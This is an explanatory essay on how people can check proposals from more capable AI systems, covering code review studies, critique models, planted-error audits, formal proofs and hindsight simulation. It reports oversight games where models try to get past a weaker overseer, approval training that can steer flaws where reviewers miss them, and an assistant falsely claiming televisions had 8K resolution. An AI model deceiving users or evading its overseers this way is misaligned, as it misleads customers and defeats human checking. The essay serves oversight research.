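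*Complex Financial Products*, in Communications of the ACM, calls this assumption less standard than the belief that some problems in NP are hard to solve, and says it could be false. The evidence for it is still indirect. According to *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), a powerful family of algorithms fails on planted dense subgraphs and related problems. In some parameter ranges, an efficient solution would also solve another problem that researchers believe is hard. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) argues from a heuristic about efficient algorithms that finding the planted part can take extremely long. However, the buyer only needs to detect that a planted part exists, which may be easier than finding it.

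Arora and colleagues also calculate how much rigging costs by comparing the expected payout when 2*n* classes are bad with the payout when none are. Buyers who purchased the loans directly would lose *n*, in units where a good class is expected to pay one half. The table applies the paper's formulas to pools of 400 loans and classes of 100 loans. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are rough.

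| What buyers purchase | Loss with random pooling | Loss with rigged pooling |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | *n* | *n* |
| All-or-nothing securities | 0.2*n* | 2*n* |
| Senior tranches | 0.01*n* | 0.1*n* |

Random pooling protects buyers, and rigging undoes part of that protection. With all-or-nothing securities, rigging leaves buyers worse off than if they had bought the loans directly. The gap between random and rigged pooling widens if the seller builds all-or-nothing securities out of other such securities. The loss from random pooling then shrinks toward zero as the market grows, while rigging can cost buyers half of what all the loans together should pay.

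In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove the rigging even after the loans default, so the rigging is a credence quality. An honest seller has no simple way to prove innocence either. Unlike the investors in the simulation by Coval and colleagues, these buyers have every probability right.

Random pooling almost never produces such a pattern, so for AI proposals the result applies to flaws that something has steered into places where nobody can find them. Training on reviewers' approval could steer flaws there without any intent to deceive. An ordinary mistake in a large patch may be hard to find for other reasons, but this result gives no reason to think that finding it is infeasible.

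### How much reviewers miss in larger changes

Checks that are feasible in principle still take someone's attention. Much of the controlled evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before accepting them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants are making review a growing bottleneck because they increase the amount of code people have to read.

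In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small code change and two larger ones. Reviewers saw 31 lines of code for the small change, and 233 and 490 for the larger ones. They found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones.

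The defects differed between changes, so the researchers also compared a single type, a function call with its inputs in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change. When the 490-line change was the first larger change they saw, they caught one such defect in it 36% of the time and another 32%.

To spot swapped inputs, a reviewer has to compare two separate pieces of code. The study's averages suggest that the size of a change matters more for such defects than for those visible in one place. Reviewers found 76% of the defects that required a comparison in the small change, 35% in the 490-line change and 21% in the 233-line change, which had the more complicated logic. For defects visible in one place, the figures were 50%, 35% and 41%, in the same order. This fits the argument about interactions, but only six of the defects required a comparison.

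It is unclear why reviewers did worse on the larger changes. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so some may have been tired or bored by the end, and only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review finished all three. Reviewers also spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and only 3 to 7 seconds per line on the larger ones, so they may have missed more because they read faster rather than because the code overloaded them. Baum and colleagues expected overload to affect people with less working memory most, but found no clear sign of this. Whatever the cause, the selector misses more when the proposal is larger.

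A longer list of files also puts some of them nearer the end, where reviewers can be more likely to miss a defect. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues gave 106 developers a five-file change with two defects, and swapped the positions of the two faulty files for half of them. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if half the reviewers would find it in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing line that lets a program run on into the wrong instructions.

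Records from real projects are less clear. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes on GitHub. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file would get any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files lower the odds by about 60%.

Files were least likely to need a later bug fix if they came from changes of around ten files, and more likely if the change was much smaller or much larger, so fewer comments did not simply mean more bugs. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may leave out context that reviewers need. Their measure of bugs is probably crude, because it counts well over half of all files as faulty. The data are also observational, so small and large changes may differ in ways other than size.

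*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline, from 95.2% correct answers on a simple percentage problem to 47.8% on a complex optimization problem. This is weak evidence about checking. The study had 21 to 36 participants at a time and no control group, and it scored people's own answers, which they could work out with or without ChatGPT. The four problems also came from different areas of mathematics, so they differed in more than complexity. The participants' reports of their confidence are even weaker evidence.

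### When the proposer is more capable than the checker

A more capable generator can produce more complex proposals, and it may also understand them better than the selector does. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this gap with AI models in both roles. In four games, one model tried to get past another that was overseeing it. The researchers measured how well models of different strengths did in each role, then estimated how often a weaker model would successfully oversee a much stronger one.

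The researchers expressed strength as an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. For general capability, they used ratings based on votes in Chatbot Arena. They also gave each model separate ratings for the two roles in each game, because the same gap in general capability can matter more in one game than in another.

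With a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate ranged from 9.4% in a role-played scenario to 51.7% in debates that the weaker model judged. These estimates allow for intermediate models that bridge the gap in steps, each overseeing the next, but every step has to succeed. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

The wide range suggests that the form of the check matters a lot. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In another of the games, extra capability helped the overseen models more than the overseers. All four games were much simpler than real oversight, the models played assigned roles, and Arena votes are an imperfect measure of capability. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often people would succeed in overseeing an AI system.

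Engels and colleagues also describe a case where the capability gap stops mattering. They had models write programs for a game in which players take turns counting upward by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once a model had found the best strategy, being more capable gave it no further advantage. Likewise, if a proposal is simple enough for the selector to check completely, a more capable generator cannot include anything she would miss. The gap therefore matters more for complex proposals.

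### Designs and rules that keep checking manageable

Good design can stop the number of interactions from growing so quickly. Suppose a system has 100 parts, divided into ten modules of ten, and each module affects the others only through an interface, a fixed set of ways to use it. A reviewer can then check the 45 pairs of parts inside each module and the 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495 checks instead of 4,950. If designers group modules into larger modules in the same way, a system of *n* parts needs 5(*n* − 1) checks. A system of 1,000 parts needs 4,995, or about five per part, so a reviewer whose time grows in proportion to the size of the system can still do them all.

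Checking modules separately works only if they affect each other through their interfaces alone. Two modules that share a database or an outside library can interfere with each other in ways that neither interface shows, so the reviewer also has to check for interactions outside the interfaces.

Dividing up the review helps less than this arithmetic might suggest. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 developers and students reviewed the same code, either as one combined change or as two separate ones. Those who got separate changes reported fewer problems that did not exist, but they found no more of the real defects. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested smaller reviews rather than a more modular design, since the code was the same in both cases. Splitting a review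 can even hide an interaction, because one person may approve the limit on reset emails while another approves the expiring links.

Restricting how a generator constructs its proposals can also help, including against rigged pools. Arora and colleagues describe tamperproof designs for their simple model. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, covers more realistic securities by prescribing the network that links loans to pools. The seller still decides which loan goes in which position, but the network has no dense part where the seller could concentrate the bad loans. Buyers may be unable to check an arbitrary network for dense parts, but mathematicians can construct a particular network and prove it has none. The buyer then only has to check that the seller used that network, which is easy.

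The prescribed network is an expander, in which any small set of loans reaches many different pools. Suppose each loan belongs to ten pools, as can happen when securities only refer to loans and do not own them. Suppose the expander also guarantees that any small set of loans reaches at least nine times as many pools as it has loans. If 50 loans are bad, they fill 500 places, spread over at least 450 pools. Counting one place in each of those pools leaves at most 50 places, so at most 50 pools can contain more than one bad loan. At least 400 pools therefore contain exactly one bad loan, wherever the seller puts the bad loans.

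Zuckerman considered using an apparently random arrangement instead, for example one produced by scrambling the current time. But the seller could try different times, or rename the loans, until a profitable arrangement came up. A generator that can retry until a proposal passes has the same kind of freedom.

Many website operators already use rules of this kind. They do not let visitors post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because harmful code is hard to recognize in it, and they accept a simpler format that cannot express such code. The developer could likewise require every patch to create its reset links with one library that an expert has approved. She would then only have to check that the patch used that library, instead of having to judge whichever one the generator chose. For some attributes, she could also demand a formal proof, which a computer can check even when it is very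 long.

Such rules exclude some good proposals, and somebody has to design them correctly. Zuckerman's network limits where a seller can put bad loans but not how many there are, so a portfolio of only bad loans would still satisfy the rule. A rule also covers only the problems its designers thought of. Requiring an approved library for reset links would not stop a prankster from flooding a customer's inbox with reset emails.

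## Critique models as a way to expose hidden flaws

The developer with the web shop missed the guessable links, but after a warning she could confirm the problem in minutes by guessing one. A critique model is an AI model that gives such warnings by reading a proposal and listing the flaws it finds. The selector then only has to judge whether each flaw is real and whether it matters.

The critique becomes part of *v*(*x*), what the selector detects about a proposal. If the model warns about the library in the third patch but not about the one in the matching sound patch, the developer can choose between the two patches based on soundness.

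How well a selector can use a critic model to avoid hidden flaws depends on the critic's errors and on whether she can spot them. Suppose the critic flags a share *d* of flawed patches and a share *f* of sound ones. If she can rely only on these warnings, the flaw can lower a patch's chance of being picked by at most *d* − *f*. If she can check each warning and ignore the false ones, the limit rises to *d*. With *d* at 70% and *f* at 20%, checking raises the limit from 50 to 70 percentage points.

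A human selector cannot evaluate some of the warnings a critique model produces. If the model flags a homemade encryption routine as weak, the selector may understand the mathematics no better than before, and can then only decide whether to trust the model.

The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that a patch is sound. If 40% of patches are flawed and the critic catches 70% of those and raises no false alarms, one in six of the patches it passes is flawed.

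### From summaries to peer review

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. The measurements also suggested that even large models left relevant knowledge out of their critiques.

Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

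AI critics have since come into wide use. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Software teams increasingly have a second model review each AI-written patch because people cannot keep up. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

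### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers often plant flaws so that they know what is there to find and can measure what a critic misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review services. The first batch was too easy to find, so Litvak made subtler errors, often by deleting a sentence that a reader would need.

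The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times turned up no new errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which leave nothing on the page for a reader to notice. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before collecting data) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many measures and published only those that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, but no system did.

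Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the original papers had their own problems, but an editor would have to read them all to find out. An AI judge matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions, so small differences between systems mean little.

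A larger audit did measure false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers and tested twelve reviewer systems. One was their own, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers, runs code to check numbers and uses algebra software to check equations. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that each of four systems caught when given the same detailed instructions.

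| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools (Claude Code) | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, probably because a paper can misreport another paper without looking wrong. The unsound library is similar because the fact that mattered was not in the patch. Skepthical did best on citation errors because it always retrieved the cited papers. But in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, three systems that did not have to retrieve the papers caught 58 to 60% of these errors, slightly more than Skepthical.

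Zubeldia and colleagues also created each kind of error in three grades, from subtle to blatant. In mathematics, the subtle errors included a wrong sign on a minor term, and the blatant ones included an equation with impossible units. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The grades mainly describe how obvious an error is, so they do not show whether critics catch the most harmful ones. A harmful error can be as small as one wrong line of code that makes password reset links guessable.

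On unaltered copies of the papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematics was the main source of false positives. The researchers counted only definite objections, not tentative ones or matters of opinion.

### How well experts rate AI criticism

Kim and colleagues studied criticisms of real papers with no planted errors. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

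GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have kept out weaker points that a human would have listed.

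These scientists, who were experts in the papers' subfields, had much the same job as a selector with a critique model. They spent 469 hours on the ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. A selector with less expertise would probably need longer or make more mistakes.

Most of the incorrect AI criticisms arose because the model lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated a minor issue. An outsider might catch the second kind of error by searching the paper, but would have trouble catching the first.

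### Reviewers that describe a flaw and accept the patch anyway

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on a problem very close to the developer's. They took 90 AI-written patches for Django, the website toolkit, that had all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a check of every result showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but could not see the stricter tests.

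At high effort, Opus still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. Every other combination of model and effort accepted more of the wrong ones, up to 78%. If a sixth of patches are wrong, as in the Django data behind the study, the share of correct patches rises from 83% before review to 91% among those Opus accepts at high effort.

The reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 163 of those reviews they named a specific concern about how the code worked, and in 111 they described the defect that made the patch wrong. Altogether, the reviewers described that defect in 257 reviews of wrong patches but rejected the patch in only 146 of them. A critic can therefore notice a flaw and still fail to act on it.

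Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. The instructions were to reject a patch only if it did not meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked. In the six cases where it clearly did, Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one wrong patch. An AI model judged what the requests required, and AI models classified the reviews, but no person validated either. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review, although the results do not make it look good.

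A developer who sees only a critic's "pass" or "fail" won't learn about a defect that the critic described and then excused. Reading the whole critique lets her decide for herself whether the defect matters. This takes more reading, but it is unclear how much more, because Shen and colleagues did not count the concerns that reviewers raised when they accepted correct patches.

### Proposals whose quality is hard to recognize

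A warning about guessable links is easy to check, but whether a research idea is worth pursuing is not. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make this judgment about AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all judgments was 49% afterward. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about.

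Baig and colleagues built the test from those judgments, keeping only pairs in which one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others did no better than chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

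With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by 10 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable could not search the web.

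Some disagreements in the researchers' discussions arose because one person had misread a proposal, which a partner could point out. This suggests that a critique could also correct misreadings. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and there a critic can offer an argument but not a flaw that the selector can simply confirm.

AI models do better when there is a definite answer. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 had to pick the sounder design in each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. It was right both times for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though the researchers had removed the easiest pairs.

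When the models chose the flawed design, they often did so because it looked more specific, open or conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked information it should have withheld, because that design disclosed the leak while the sound version didn't specify the procedure. A human selector might well make the same mistake, and the critique would then only make her more confident in the worse proposal.

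### False alarms

When real flaws are rare, most of a critic's warnings can be false even if it seldom flags correct work. At high effort, Opus rejected 55% of the wrong Django patches and 6% of the correct ones. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, about two-thirds of its rejections are justified, but if one patch in 50 is wrong, only about one rejection in six is justified. A developer who finds that most warnings are false may stop checking them.

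A false alarm can still describe a real defect. AI coders examined 27 reviews that rejected a correct Django patch. They judged that 18 described a real defect that was also in the project's official fix, and that only one described a defect that did not occur. The reviewers were mostly right about what the code did, but they had stricter standards than the project. The developer can run the code to confirm such a defect, but she still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

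### Blind spots that critics share

Using several critics helps less if they all miss the same flaws. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but they all missed the same seven. Some of the errors may have been harder than others, and some of the systems were the same model at different settings.

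Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore bring fewer separate points of view than a human panel of the same size.

The most worrying overlap is between the critic and the generator. If both wrongly learned from public code that a library is safe, the generator will use it and the critic will not object. The developer then sees the same clean critique for the third patch as for its sound counterpart, so the critique doesn't help her detect the flaw.

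What a critic learned in training can also mislead it. Opus could reproduce many of the official Django repairs from memory, but at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches whose official repair it fully remembered, compared with 31% of the other wrong patches. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted patches because they looked similar to the repair it remembered, though the problems it remembered may also have been harder to review.

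A different method of checking can find flaws that a more capable model misses. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found an error in a number theory paper that three systems built on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, had missed in 12 rounds of review. Liu helped develop this kind of system and chose the examples, so they show only that this can happen.

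Giving the critic information the generator lacked may be more dependable, as the astrophysics citation results suggest. For example, a critic that looks up each library in a current list of known flaws does not rely on what either model learned in training.

### Critics trained on human approval

Developers can train a critic the same way they train a generator, by asking people which critiques they find more helpful and rewarding the critic accordingly. This repeats the earlier problem, because the critic learns to produce critiques that look good, just as the generator learns to produce patches that look good.

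Suppose a critic could warn the developer either that a button is misaligned or that an encryption routine is weak. She can confirm the button warning at a glance and rate it highly, but the encryption warning confuses her, and she may take it for a false alarm. If her ratings are typical, training makes warnings like the first more common and warnings like the second rarer, although she needs the second kind more. The critic may also learn to describe doubtful flaws convincingly, much as training on approval has sometimes made wrong answers more convincing. These effects are predicted from how the training works, and their size would have to be measured.

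Planting flaws partly avoids the problem, because whoever trains the critic knows where the flaws are and can reward it for reporting them, whether or not the report would persuade a reader. McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs into code and describe them, though they also used human ratings of the critiques in training. A critic trained this way practices only on the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, so it may still miss flaws that nobody involved has thought of.

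## Tests, formal proofs and simulations as ways to expose hidden attributes

The developer with the web shop has to decide whether to believe a critique model's assessment of a patch. She can also run the patch on chosen inputs, ask for a mathematical proof that it has some property, or simulate what happens to the shop after she installs it. Each of these adds to *v*(*x*), what she detects about a proposal.

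### What tests cover

A test runs the patch on particular inputs and compares the result with what should happen. The developer's tests missed the guessable links. She could have exposed the flaw with a test that requested a thousand links and tried to predict the next one, but to write it she would have had to suspect that someone might guess a link.

Random tests can reveal faults that nobody foresaw, provided the faults affect enough inputs. If a patch fails on a share *q* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Three hundred tests therefore have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of inputs, but only a 0.03% chance of catching one that affects one input in a million. Passing these tests is reassuring only if real inputs resemble the random ones, and an attacker's inputs won't, because the attacker searches for the rare input that triggers the fault.

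The developer also needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which software testers call an oracle. Zietsman (2026) cites a survey which concluded that a complete oracle is impossible for most real software.

### Specifications compared with AI review

An executable specification describes required behavior in a form that a computer can run as a test. For example, it might require that a ten-item list, shown five to a page, have items 6 to 10 on its second page. Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself. He ran three small experiments to compare this kind of review with executable specifications. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug in each. AI models reviewed every function five times without seeing the specification.

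The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time. The second used code that broke the conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of these five bugs in every review, missed the fourth in one review out of five, and never found the fifth. The fifth was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by drawing a straight line, whereas bond traders use a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, Claude instead questioned whether the data were sorted, then declared the function correct.

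The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each one found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

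Detection depended on whether the code hinted at the rule or the model had already learned it. Amazon Q found the gas bug five times out of five until Zietsman removed an unused line that happened to give a clue. In the aviation function, the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft were swapped, and Claude described the swapped times as the official ones in every review.

The specifications caught all 15 bugs, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were, so this result is almost no evidence of how many bugs an ordinary specification would catch. Zietsman also chose the functions to test the argument, and two of the four reviewers in the last experiment were Anthropic models. The experiments do show that a reviewer can be consistently and confidently wrong about a rule that one line of specification would have settled.

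However, someone has to know the rule to write that line. Without the line, a patch can pass every test and still be insecure, as most of the working code in SusVibes was. A specification can also be wrong. One that contained the swapped reserve times would reject correct code and accept the bug.

### Proofs that cover every case

A formal proof can cover all inputs at once. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

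AI has made formal proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

A person can rely on a formal proof without reading it, however long it is. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in Lean in 24 days. The Lean proof has 43.1 million lines, but nobody has to read them to know that each step follows, because Lean checks the steps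 automatically.

The work also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more notable. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached the theorem by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

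### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Suppose the developer asks for a proof that nobody can reset a password without a valid link. The generator could prove this for the flawed third patch, because a stranger who guesses a link has a valid link. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't make her customers any safer. She needed a proof about how hard it is to obtain a valid link.

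A small slip can change the meaning of a formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false.

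People would notice that slip when nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds, as it did for the developer.

Reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups (26 exceptional cases). The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence against many possible mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and therefore unprovable. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to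 prove, so the proof is no evidence against that mistake.

Sometimes the formal statement differs from the claim it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

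Software has the same problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying what to prove and choosing the right model and assumptions. Their company sells help with this, but the developer's example supports their point.

### What a checked proof leaves open about the written one

People often read an explanation in ordinary language and rely on a formal proof to assure them that it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the formal proof can be valid even when the explanation is wrong. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a proof that incorrectly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The chatbot instead returned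 a different, valid proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

An AI system that keeps revising a proof until Lean accepts it is not rewarded for preserving the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to get a proof accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They say that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, but they do not say that the written proof is wrong. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares Anthropic's proof of that theorem with the papers behind it. The final statement was the right one, but some intermediate results did not match the papers. None of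 the differences Asher investigated established a mathematical error.

This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, or to a developer who bases her next decision on the explanation attached to a proven patch, though not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. Axiom's errata show that formalizing can expose mistakes in written arguments, but somebody has to compare the written argument with the formal proof.

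Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. This worst-case claim rules out a procedure that works for every text, but a careful reader may still be able to check a particular statement.

Finally, relying on a formal proof means assuming that the checker works. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, passed both Lean's checker and an outdated version of an independent one by exploiting a different bug in each. De Moura's team fixed Lean's bug within an hour of receiving a minimal example. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with several more checkers, one of which has itself been proven consistent. That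 proof depends on the consistency of a version of set theory, and it does not cover bugs in the compiler.

### Judging proposals after seeing simulated outcomes

Tests and proofs check properties that someone can state in advance. A simulation can show a person consequences that would otherwise appear only after the choice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) to train AI systems that advise shoppers.

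In ordinary training on feedback, an evaluator rates the advice right after the conversation, so they must guess how the purchase will turn out. Let *z* be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, *s* the true state of the world, including what the product is like, and *EU*(*s*, *z*) the value the shopper can expect. An immediate rating averages *EU*(*s*, *z*) over the states the shopper believes likely, so an assistant can raise the rating by making the shopper too optimistic.

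Hindsight simulation averages the same quantity over the states that a separate model, the simulator, predicts are likely. The simulator generates the outcome of the purchase, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the assistant's claims cannot distort its predictions about the product.

In the main experiments, a shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant knew the features and prices of three options. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, acted as shopper, evaluator and simulator during training.

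When Liang and colleagues trained the small model Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' true score fell to −0.71. In one example, an assistant trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on simulated outcomes produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a true score of 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the small model itself served as a less accurate simulator.

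They then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with 200 people, half using each version. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
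| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants made almost equally good first impressions, so a person choosing between them then would have had no reason to pick the better one. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants learned the true outcome rather than a simulated one. It shows that the training worked on people, but it doesn't show whether people judge well when they watch a simulation.

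### What a simulator hides

A television's resolution is easy to simulate because it either is 8K or is not, but the web shop is harder. If the simulated visitors only forget passwords and click on links, the third patch will perform very well. To expose its flaw, the simulator would have to include an attacker and reproduce the weakness in the library. A simulator that learned from the same public code as the generator might leave out both.

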